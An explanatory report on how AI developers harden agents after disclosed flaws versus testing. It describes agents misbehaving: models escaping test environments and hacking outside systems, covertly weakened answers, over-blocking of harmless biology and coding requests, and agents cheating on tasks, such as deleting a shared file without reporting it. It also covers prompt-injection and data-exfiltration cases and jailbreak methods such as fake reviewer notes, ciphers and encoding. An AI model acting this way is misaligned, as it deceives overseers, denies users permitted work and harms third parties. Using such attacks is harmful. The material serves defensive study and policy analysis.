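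Outsiders prompted other changes by reporting three flaws of the same type through Anthropic's disclosure programme between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code would read a project's settings before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. If a developer downloaded a project from the internet just to look it over, any command that someone had put in those settings would run at once. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer.

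Another report concerned Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs its code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The virtual machine could contact only approved addresses, including that of Anthropic's own service. Someone showed that instructions in a malicious file could make Claude use an attacker's API key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was approved, much as the browser had allowed the Teams address in EchoLeak. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry any credential other than the virtual machine's own.

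Anthropic also learned from a simulated attack on its own staff. In February 2026, an internal red team emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt included an instruction, placed among ordinary-looking steps, to read a file of cloud passwords and send it to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter that looks for text contradicting the user's wishes could not catch the attack, because the user had entered the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped it.

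OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT's business customers on 13 February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts from 4 June. The setting disables features that an attacker could use to get data out of a conversation. ChatGPT can still browse, for instance, but only through saved copies of web pages, so no request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) calls prompt injection an emerging risk and doesn't name any attack that led to the change. OpenAI seems to have anticipated the danger, informed by several years of published research.

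Several containment changes in the summer of 2026 followed accidents, not malicious use. During AI laboratories' own security tests, models had reached real systems they were not supposed to touch. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists a classifier that stops a model in real time if it tries to leave a test environment, stronger isolation for the riskiest internal tests, and new rules for outside testers. By default, these testers must keep their test environments offline and store API keys outside them.

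Companies choose what to publish, and most would rather thank a researcher than admit that criminals found a flaw first, so some of these changes may owe more to abuse than the companies' announcements suggest. Attackers do use prompt injection. The security company Ox Security examined more than 540,000 open-source software components between July and October 2026. About a quarter of the AI agent add-ons it flagged as suspicious contained injections or similar manipulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. But when developers have given a specific reason for limiting a product, they have usually cited a report from someone who meant to help.

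The tools that limit agents can also have security flaws. Docker Sandboxes, a product for running programming agents in isolation, keeps passwords outside the sandbox, as Claude Code's web version does. In November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw that, after a change to a third-party add-on, could send those passwords to a destination the user had never approved. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* credits a researcher at Endor Labs with the discovery and mentions no confirmed widespread attacks.

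### What users give up

Lockdown Mode protects people by taking away much of what makes an agent useful. It turns off or restricts live web access, images in answers, file downloads, connections to other services, and ChatGPT's modes for doing research or carrying out tasks by itself. OpenAI says most users don't need it. An executive at a company that spies are targeting may find the protection worth these limits, but someone who pays for an agent to book trains probably won't.

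A less obvious drawback of CaMeL is that Ana couldn't simply tell her assistant to do whatever Tom's email asks, because the planner fixes the steps in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version completed fewer tasks, though the loss tended to shrink as models improved and was modest with the strongest ones. Filters can also keep agents from finishing tasks. In one test that Help Net Security describes, a detector that discarded suspicious documents left the agent able to finish only 16% of its users' tasks while under attack.

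Protection that gets in the way also tempts people to turn it off. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupt the agent more. Users turn on Claude Code's sandbox themselves and can loosen it, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that the sandbox doesn't cover everything that runs in a session. Add-on tools, for example, need a wider sandbox around the whole program.

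For Cowork, whose users often can't judge whether a computer command is safe, Anthropic made the boundary permanent, but this created other problems. In the first version, the whole product became unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so the company moved the user-facing part outside and left only code execution inside. Corporate security teams also complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards but can't watch events as they happen, so the boundary that limits the damage from an attack can also delay its detection.

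## What moves developers to act, and whether testing could teach the same

Microsoft and Anthropic had an obvious reason to stop outsiders from hijacking their agents, because the files at risk belonged to their own customers. In a romance scam, however, the paying customer is the fraudster. The victim has probably never paid the company whose model wrote the letters, so she can't take her business elsewhere. Unless her loss also costs the developer money, the developer can learn exactly how the scam worked and still have no financial reason to stop it.

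### Who pays for fraud

In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them don't suffer from the failure. They give the example of card fraud at cash machines. If a customer disputed a withdrawal, an American bank had to refund her unless it could show that she was cheating. A British bank could usually insist that its system was secure and that she was mistaken or lying. British banks still spent more on security than American banks, and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore think the British banks' staff became careless because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously.

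Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019), in *Fool Me Twice?*, describe a company's decision about security with a short formula:

profit = K − Pr(effort) × cost − effort

Here K is a constant, Pr(effort) is the chance of a breach, which falls as the company spends more on prevention, and cost is what a breach would cost the company. The company does best to keep spending until the last dollar of effort saves it one dollar of expected cost. The formula leaves out other people's losses unless somebody makes the company pay for them.

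Suppose a better fraud filter would cost a chatbot company $1 million a year and save strangers $10 million. If the company bears 2% of those losses through complaints and bad press, the filter saves it only $200,000 and isn't worth buying for the company. The company would have to bear more than 10% of the losses for the filter to save it money overall.

In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore looked for this effect in complaints to the FBI. He separated crimes for which a bank or another intermediary is usually liable, such as card fraud, from those for which the victim usually pays, such as romance scams and fake invoices.

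| Year | Reported losses where an intermediary is usually liable | Reported losses where the victim usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.9 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 2022 | $0.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2023 | $0.6 billion | $11.5 billion |

Moore argues that banks work hard to prevent losses they would have to cover, and that criminals have moved to crimes the banks have less reason to fight. But the crimes he compares differ in more than who is liable. In 2023 the average reported loss was about $1,600 for crimes where banks would have to cover the loss and $38,000 for the others, and companies that paid fake invoices lost an average of $137,000. A fake invoice would probably be for more than a fraudulent card purchase whoever was liable, so the figures fit Moore's explanation but don't show how much of the difference liability caused.

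He also describes falling for a fraud himself. In April 2024 he paid a fake request for $789.99 through PayPal, and reported it the next evening. PayPal closed the case 18 minutes later because he had authorised the payment, and told him to contact the seller. The money stayed in his bank for more than a day after that, so he might have stopped the payment if PayPal had told him to call the bank at once.

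Moore would make whoever can prevent a fraud at the lowest cost pay for it, even if others are more to blame. That isn't always the AI developer. A company whose model writes one flattering letter knows little about what the customer will do with it, while the victim's bank can see her sending her savings to a stranger. The developer had a much better view of the dating studio that ran thousands of AI personas, described in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Making developers liable for every scam letter would also give them a reason to refuse many innocent letters.

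### Publicity and customers

Bad publicity can make other people's losses hurt the company too, but the company can respond by improving its image. In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022) used job advertisements to show that companies looked for more security staff after a breach, but also for more lawyers and public relations staff. *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches*, another account of this research, reports that the public relations hiring came sooner. Public scrutiny still helped by pushing companies towards hiring people who could fix the problem.

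Investors seem to forget breaches quickly. In a study described in Warwick Business School's *Bosses more likely than rivals to receive pay rise after cyber attack*, news of a breach depressed a company's share price for only a few days. Its chief executive was no more likely to lose the job, and several years later was more likely to have had a pay rise. The breach did hurt the company, which paid lower dividends and spent less on research for up to five years. Research described by the London School of Economics suggests that the economic damage falls more on private citizens and the wider economy than on the individual company.

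Customers could reward safer products if they could recognise them. Anderson and Moore compare software to a used-car market with 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so soon only bad cars are for sale and the price falls to about $1,000. Software buyers can't check security claims either, so they won't pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to provide it.

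Independent tests such as FAR.AI's make AI models easier to compare, but they don't give every buyer a reason to care about misuse. A bank choosing an assistant for its staff will worry about prompt injection, because the bank itself could lose money. It gains almost nothing from a model that refuses to help strangers commit fraud, and is worse off if the model also refuses to help the bank's fraud investigators.

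### Lawsuits and regulators

Letting victims sue is the most direct way to make developers pay for part of the harm. Buckman and colleagues compared American states' data breach laws, using 4,622 organisations that had at least one breach between 2005 and 2016. Companies in states that let affected consumers sue averaged 0.054 fewer repeat breaches a year. Requirements to notify the state's attorney general had no clear effect.

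The paper's claim that lawsuits reduce repeat breaches by up to 50% is hard to believe. That figure comes from dividing the estimated reduction of 0.054 breaches a year by 0.108, a constant in the regression. The organisations actually averaged only 0.036 repeat breaches a year, which is less than the estimated reduction. The direction of the effect was the same in several versions of the analysis, but lawsuits also give companies a reason to hide breaches, and hidden breaches would look like an improvement in these data.

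Regulators scrutinised Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, mainly because of what the companies' own agents had done. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during security tests. More incidents followed, including one in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide.

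The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, announced an industry-wide investigation on 30 September. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, on 14 October, and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. By 4 November it had not announced legal action against either company.

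The investigation could still affect how Anthropic treats misuse. The company warned investors that the investigation might lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, the FTC has previously acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data. It might apply similar reasoning to weak safeguards against criminals. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when an agent they instruct in a security test hacks someone. When a criminal misuses a model, the criminal gives the instructions, so the FTC would need a different argument to hold the developer liable.

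Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of annual sales. It asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

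Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face.

Both investigations therefore began with accidents. Two other government actions that year did not, but criminals didn't prompt those either. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight American states sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, arguing that ChatGPT harms minors who use it. The jailbreak that led to the export controls on Claude Fable 5 came from researchers at Amazon.

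### Spending before and after a breach

If abuse teaches organisations which security measures to spend money on, those that spend after a breach should get good value. Kwon and Johnson (2014) tested this on American healthcare organisations in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*. According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, their data covered 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009. They classed security measures adopted before an incident as proactive and those adopted in response to one as reactive.

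They then estimated how each type of investment changed the rate of later security failures. A hazard ratio of 1 means the investment made no difference, and a ratio of 0.9 means the failure rate was 10% lower. In a version of the analysis based on what the security products cost, each extra unit of proactive spending had a hazard ratio of 0.960, a 4% reduction in the failure rate. The ratio for reactive spending was 0.998, practically no change.

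The margin of error around the second figure is wide enough to include a reduction of about 3%, so the result doesn't prove that money spent after a breach is wasted. Organisations that buy protection early may also be better run in other ways. Kwon and Johnson corrected for this statistically, but such corrections can miss things the data don't record, such as a competent head of security.

Where a legal mandate applied, the reduction in failures from proactive spending shrank from 4% to about 1%. This may be because organisations under a mandate buy what the rules require instead of working out where they are weak. But these organisations also had far fewer failures overall, so the smaller reduction is a poor argument against mandates.

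In Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson argued that prevention is itself a way of learning, because an organisation has to look for its own weak points. He was answering people who favour learning from attacks because threats change too quickly for anyone to know in advance where to invest. His argument seems to contradict Barth and colleagues, whose reactive defender eventually does almost as well as a well-informed planner. But that defender learns from thousands of attacks, and a hospital may have one breach in five years. A chatbot company that sees thousands of scams a month is more like Barth and colleagues' defender, at least for scams.

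Later studies complicate Kwon and Johnson's result but don't overturn it. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 102 American organisations that ransomware gangs had attacked in 2019 or 2020 to one of similar size in the same industry that hadn't reported an attack. For each organisation, the study counted how many of five basic security functions, from identifying what needs protection to recovering after an attack, were covered by its security products. Between 2018 and 2022, the average rose from 1.54 to 2.42 among the victims and from 1.51 to 1.93 among the others.

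The attacks therefore seem to have made organisations buy a wider range of protection. But Hajizada and colleagues counted products and didn't check whether the victims had fewer breaches afterwards. An attack could easily prompt a company to spend more without much benefit, as Kwon and Johnson's figures suggest.

Evidence on repeat breaches is mixed. *Fool Me Twice?* found that companies had fewer later breaches if the previous one had affected more people, as one would expect if a damaging breach leads to real repairs. An earlier, preliminary analysis by the same group found nearly the opposite. Across the 2,488 breaches in *Do Organizations Learn from a Data Breach?* (Buckman, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2017), the next breach came sooner when the previous one had exposed personal records. Organisations that exposed personal records may have held more data worth stealing.

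### What attackers reveal

Even if a breach is a poor guide to spending, attackers might still reveal weaknesses that paid testers wouldn't find, since their aims differ. A tester usually tries to get a forbidden answer out of a model, because that is what the developer asked for and can score. The dating studio wanted subscription fees and needed few forbidden answers, if any. A red team that tested only for those could have given the model a perfect score while the studio was charging thousands of lonely people.

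Criminals also keep trying after a safeguard works. When Claude began refusing questions from the covert biology platform, its operator rewrote the software to send them to other models. A tester hired to attack Claude would normally report the refusal and stop there. The operator still needed answers, and his workaround showed how little one company's refusal might achieve.

Testers can't legally steal a stranger's API key and run up the bill, or defraud real pensioners to find out which story works best. They also can't easily reproduce the variety of people who misuse a popular product. OpenAI, for example, prepared for political disinformation but encountered medical spam.

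But a developer can copy much of this once someone has thought of it. It could hire former fraud investigators and ask them to use the model to get money from volunteers who have agreed to play the victims. It could lend testers a consenting customer's key, or let them combine any models they like to complete a job. A company that had done this in 2020 might well have found the medical spam. Such tests would cost more than asking a model for bomb recipes, and someone would have to decide that testing for fraud against strangers was worth the expense.

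Testing can't easily show which scams criminals use every day, because that information comes only from real cases. Developers can get some of it from police reports, banks and competitors, as well as from their own services.

### What permitted testers have found

Testers have other advantages. They can attack a product before its release, when a mistake hasn't yet hurt anyone and the developer still has time to change the design. They record everything they try, including the failures, whereas a criminal's user account may contain only the part of the job he gave to that model. Testers can also repeat an attack after the repair to see whether it still works.

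The most detailed public account of government testing is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested several versions of the classifiers that guard Claude, before and after release.

Some of the weaknesses testers found were simple. They could get past an early classifier by adding a note falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched this. Testers also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and swapped characters, or broke harmful phrases into innocent-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer text. One team built a system that automatically improved a weak jailbreak until it worked on a wide range of requests.

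Another universal jailbreak hid the whole harmful exchange from the classifiers by encoding it. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to address the entire class of attack, instead of blocking the one example. So a report from testers was enough to prompt a broad repair. But Anthropic doesn't say how much harder the new design was to break, and a company describing a successful partnership has little reason to dwell on what it missed.

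The testers had help that criminals don't get. Anthropic gave them unreleased prototypes, descriptions of how the safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses, and unprotected versions of the model. They could perfect an attack on an unprotected model and add the safeguards back step by step. They also saw the classifier's score for each attempt, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close. At critical times they were in touch with Anthropic's engineers every day.

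With that much access, a small team can find in weeks what outsiders might need years to discover. It may also find weaknesses that outsiders would never discover, and the developer then spends time on repairs that stop nobody. That extra work is reasonable where one successful attack could kill thousands of people. It is harder to justify for fraud, where the developer mostly needs to know what ordinary criminals are doing.

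Bug bounties come closer to the variety of real attackers. Anthropic says its public programmes bring in varied reports from a wide range of people, while expert teams are better at finding subtle flaws that require deep technical knowledge. Automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red add persistence, since a program can keep trying variations without a break. But bounty hunters look for whatever the company has offered to pay for, and an automated attacker pursues the goal its developers gave it, so neither is likely to uncover a misuse the company didn't anticipate, such as planning a business around fake dating apps.

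Testing isn't always harmless either. The incidents that set off the American and European investigations happened largely because agents in security tests reached real systems. Hugging Face's systems were hacked with no criminal involved. Tests have no victims only if developers contain them properly, and in 2026 several developers failed to do so.

Developers could measure how much they learn from abuse beyond what testing has already shown them. Whenever they fixed a weakness that a criminal had used, they could record whether a tester had already reported it and, if so, why it hadn't been fixed. These records would distinguish what they had learned from abuse from repairs they had merely put off. METR's account of its own near misses in 2026 comes close to this kind of record.

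### Getting the lesson to other developers

A lesson from either source is much more useful if it reaches every company with the same weakness, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Someone who discovers a flaw in five companies' models has to find and fill in five different forms to report it.

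One of OpenAI's reporting forms has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI has 53. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know which channels existed, and some people post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

Most forms also leave out details that a developer needs to fix the problem. They ask for the model's name but often not its version, or whether the person used it through the company's website, an API or another firm's product. The platform was the key detail when Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked their biological classifiers.

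Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to connect the existing reporting systems, so that people can report a flaw to several of them with one form. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine the later questions, only six of which are compulsory. FLARE-AI then produces a standard report that other software can read, and the reporter chooses which developers, agencies and databases receive it. It doesn't keep a central copy by default.

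Security researchers tried early versions of the system by reporting real flaws they had found, and the team changed questions that were confusing. Nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. It can't make a company act on a report. It also sends the details of a working attack to more people, any of whom might leak them before every developer has finished its fix. In Tensor Trust, players who could read a successful attack sometimes reused it on someone else.

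Researchers also need to know that reporting a flaw won't get them into trouble. Testing a jailbreak looks much like using one to a developer's monitoring system, so an honest tester could lose an account or be sued. Longpre and colleagues call for safe harbours, which protect people who test in good faith. The developer's permission isn't always enough. If a model produces sexual images of children, keeping one as evidence may be a crime, and few of the reporting systems explain what to do. FLARE-AI stops such reports and directs the person to the proper authorities.

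A developer that catches criminals abusing its own model, rather than hearing of a flaw from outsiders, can usually decide how much to tell competitors, and it may not want to advertise the weakness. Governments have begun to limit that discretion. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed a European code of practice that commits them to reporting serious incidents. Both told the European Commission about their agents' attacks before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Infobae reports that a US presidential task force has told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, after Anthropic and OpenAI were slow to report some.

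These reports go to governments, so other developers benefit only if officials pass on the technical details. It is also unclear how much misuse the reporting duties will reveal. An agent that hacks another company is clearly an incident, but a chatbot that writes two hundred love letters for a fraudster looks like ordinary use to the developer.

Research on data breaches is a limited guide to whether such duties make companies safer. In the 2017 study by Buckman and colleagues, organisations that had to report to their state's attorney general had their next breach sooner, but that could mean only that more breaches came to light. The study also found shorter gaps between breaches in states with a breach notification law, but 98% of the breaches were in such states, leaving only about 40 for comparison. Companies can also report only what they notice, so if the law punishes late reports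 but doesn't require them to look for misuse, a company that barely monitors its customers will have little to report.

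## Whether resisting abuse makes a system more reliable

Most people who use an AI system never attack it. They want it to understand their requests, answer consistently, and admit when it doesn't know something. If abuse leads developers to make systems harder to abuse, those changes directly benefit these users only when they also make the systems more reliable.

### Faults that attackers reach first

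Some faults cause trouble with or without an attacker. The Morris worm exploited a missing length check in the fingerd program, but a user who pasted in too much text might have crashed the program the same way. Adding the check helps in both cases. Attackers tend to find such faults sooner because they deliberately try strange inputs, which ordinary users enter only by accident.

Language models have similar faults. Suppose a supplier's email to Ana, the owner of the small firm, ends with "please forward this to everyone in accounts". The supplier is talking to Ana, but an assistant that obeys every instruction it reads will forward the email without asking her. A prompt injection exploits the same confusion. A model that consistently followed its user's instructions and treated everything else as information would be harder to hijack and would make fewer mistakes like this one.

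But training on attacks doesn't necessarily produce that model, as the tests by Nasr and colleagues showed. A model that has only learned to recognise the wording of known injections would still forward the supplier's email.

Other attacks use inputs that ordinary users would almost never produce. Few people write to a chatbot in Morse code, and the opponent that beat KataGo with a ring of stones was poor at ordinary Go. Fixing such faults does little for honest users, and it harms them if it makes the system worse at other tasks.

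### The trade-off in image recognition

Researchers have measured that loss in image classifiers by training them on pictures altered to fool them. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), which used a standard collection of small pictures called CIFAR-10, this training raised a classifier's accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. A user who was never attacked would have seen more than two and a half times as many mistakes.

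*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that this loss is unavoidable for some tasks. In its example, a program sorts items into two classes using one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue points to the right class 95% of the time. Each weak clue is barely better than chance, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every clue slightly can't reverse the strong clue but can make the weak ones point the wrong way.

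Suppose a program gets 99 of 100 items right when nobody interferes. The strong clue is wrong for five items, and the program makes only one mistake, so it must follow the faint clues on at least four of those five. If an attacker reverses the faint clues on the other 95 items, the program can't distinguish them from items on which the strong clue is wrong. It therefore follows the faint clues at least four times in five, this time mistakenly, and gets at most 19 of the 100 items right. A program that used only the strong clue would get 95 right with or without an attacker.

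In general, if the strong clue is right with probability p and the program's ordinary error rate is δ, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p at 0.95, a program that is 96% accurate on ordinary items can be at most 76% accurate under attack. More training data can't remove this limit, because the limit comes from the clues themselves.

Real tasks may not have that structure. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* describes a different problem, in which the best possible program is both accurate and robust, but training on attacks can lower ordinary accuracy when the developer has too few examples. A 2021 survey, *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, found no consensus on what causes the loss and mentions a third possible cause, the training methods of the time.

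Training on attacks sometimes helped with ordinary pictures too. Tsipras and colleagues saw this when they had few training examples, especially with handwritten digits, but the benefit shrank and then reversed as they added more. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) improved results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because altered and ordinary pictures have different statistical properties. The type of network they used rescales its internal signals based on the average and spread of the pictures it is processing, so mixing the two kinds gives it misleading averages.

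Xie and colleagues therefore kept separate averages for altered pictures during training and discarded those averages afterwards. This raised the accuracy of their EfficientNet-B7 classifier from 84.5% to 85.2%. On a set of unusually difficult natural photographs, its accuracy rose by 7 percentage points, to 44.7%. Larger networks benefited more than smaller ones. But when the team trained a smaller classifier only on altered pictures, its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 81.7% to 78.2%.

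Training on attacks can make a system more reliable if developers do it carefully. But Xie and colleagues were trying to improve accuracy rather than stop attackers. They also generated all the altered pictures themselves, so the benefit didn't depend on anyone abusing a classifier.

### A million requests a day

Hardening a chatbot against abuse often makes it refuse harmless requests too. *FORTRESS* (2025) tested language models on 500 expert-written prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and on a harmless version of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low average risk score, 14.09 out of 100, but the highest score for refusing harmless requests, 21.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 1.4 for such refusals, but its risk score was 66.29.

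Those models are long out of date, and the companies that made them may have had different priorities, so the comparison can't show that hardening a particular model makes it refuse more. Moving a filter's threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other, but a better filter improves that trade-off, as Anthropic's later classifiers did.

Even a very accurate filter blocks mostly harmless requests when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so only about 1% of its blocks are correct:

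99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

The table shows how this share changes with the false positive rate and the amount of abuse. The filter catches 99% of malicious requests in every row.

| Malicious requests per million | False positive rate | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
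| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

Improving the catch rate in the first row to 100% would stop one more attack a day. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would prevent about 9,000 legitimate requests from being wrongly flagged. The second improvement is clearly worth more if a missed attack means a spam message, but the developer may reasonably prefer the first if a missed attack could mean an epidemic.

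The first and last rows use the same filter. A much larger share of blocks are correct in the last row only because there is more abuse to catch, and an honest user is equally likely to have a request blocked in both. A developer who judged the filter by that share would think that an increase in abuse had improved it.

A second check can reduce the number of harmless requests blocked. If a slower, equally accurate filter examined only the 10,098 requests that the first one flagged, the two together would block about 98 attacks and 100 harmless requests. This assumes that the filters make unrelated mistakes. But both are likely to misclassify a question about growing a virus for a vaccine, so the gain would be smaller.

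False positives also affect some users more than others. If 1% of a service's requests concern biology and a filter blocks all of them, the filter's average false positive rate is about 1%. Most customers would never notice the filter, but a biology teacher would find the service useless for work.

### What Claude Fable 5 refused

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier blocked a question, the system passed it to a less capable Claude model, so users still got an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

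Anthropic's reason was its own assessment that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmless and dangerous work can look very similar in this field. For instance, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

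The cybersecurity filter was also stricter than in any of the company's earlier launches. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The classifier that Anthropic retrained in June, after the Amazon researchers' report, made the product less reliable for honest programmers because it flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company didn't say how many more.

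On 7 August, Anthropic announced an improvement to the biology filter. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier passed about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. People could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions.

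If the filter in the first row of the table wrongly blocked 85% fewer requests and still caught 99 attacks, it would block about 1,500 harmless requests a day, and 6% of its blocks would be correct. Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed for this calculation for Fable 5. It says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful requests and advanced research with possible dangerous uses, but doesn't say how many of these the classifier misses. Some of the 85% reduction could therefore have come from letting more harmful requests through, which would make the system less robust.

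Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design gained little from the August update. Anthropic says Fable 5 is still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, and that it wants to give vetted researchers wider access instead.

This improvement had little to do with attackers. Developers can learn from examples of attacks what a filter should stop, but they have to study harmless requests to find out what it stops by mistake. A company that learned only from abuse would keep adding examples of attacks, and its filter might well block more harmless requests as a result.

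### Answers that were worse on purpose

At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers, without telling users, when the system detected requests about cutting-edge AI development (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

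A hidden safeguard is attractive because an attacker who doesn't know it has stopped him has no reason to try another wording. But it also affects honest users who never trigger it, because a programmer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the problem was hard, the model made a mistake, or the developer intended the answer to be poor. A visible block is annoying, but the user at least knows to look elsewhere. Rabanser and colleagues count a system's ability to signal when it is likely to fail as part of reliability, and by hiding the safeguard, Anthropic had removed that signal on purpose.

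### Cheating and guessing

A model can do very well on one part of reliability and badly on another. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in which an agent could tamper with the scoring, break a rule or reach its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. For example, an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

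OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

GPT-6.2 Astra did much worse at admitting ignorance. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly at its highest effort setting, it gave wrong answers to 59% and declined to answer the rest. The testing firm calls this 59% the hallucination rate. The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, and only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more factual questions correctly in the firm's tests. But a user who asks about something the model doesn't know will more often get a wrong answer than an admission of ignorance.

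Other companies' hallucination figures can measure something quite different. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's September launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for the same model.

Neither Gray Swan's cheating test nor Artificial Analysis' test measures the effect of abuse. Neither involves an attacker or compares a system before and after its developer fixed a weakness that criminals had exploited. The results therefore don't show whether abuse made GPT-6.2 Astra cheat less or whether hardening made it guess more. A developer could measure such effects by giving a system the same ordinary tasks just before and just after a security fix, as Anthropic could have done with the June classifier.

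The likely causes of both faults also have little to do with criminals. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's view that models often learn to cheat because training rewards them for passing a check, even if they skipped the work it was meant to verify. Similarly, many tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores encourage guessing. Artificial Analysis designed its test to discourage this. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, when the test was introduced in 2025, its main score deducted as much for a wrong answer as it awarded for a right one, and deducted nothing for "I don't know". Developers can correct these rewards before anyone misuses the model.

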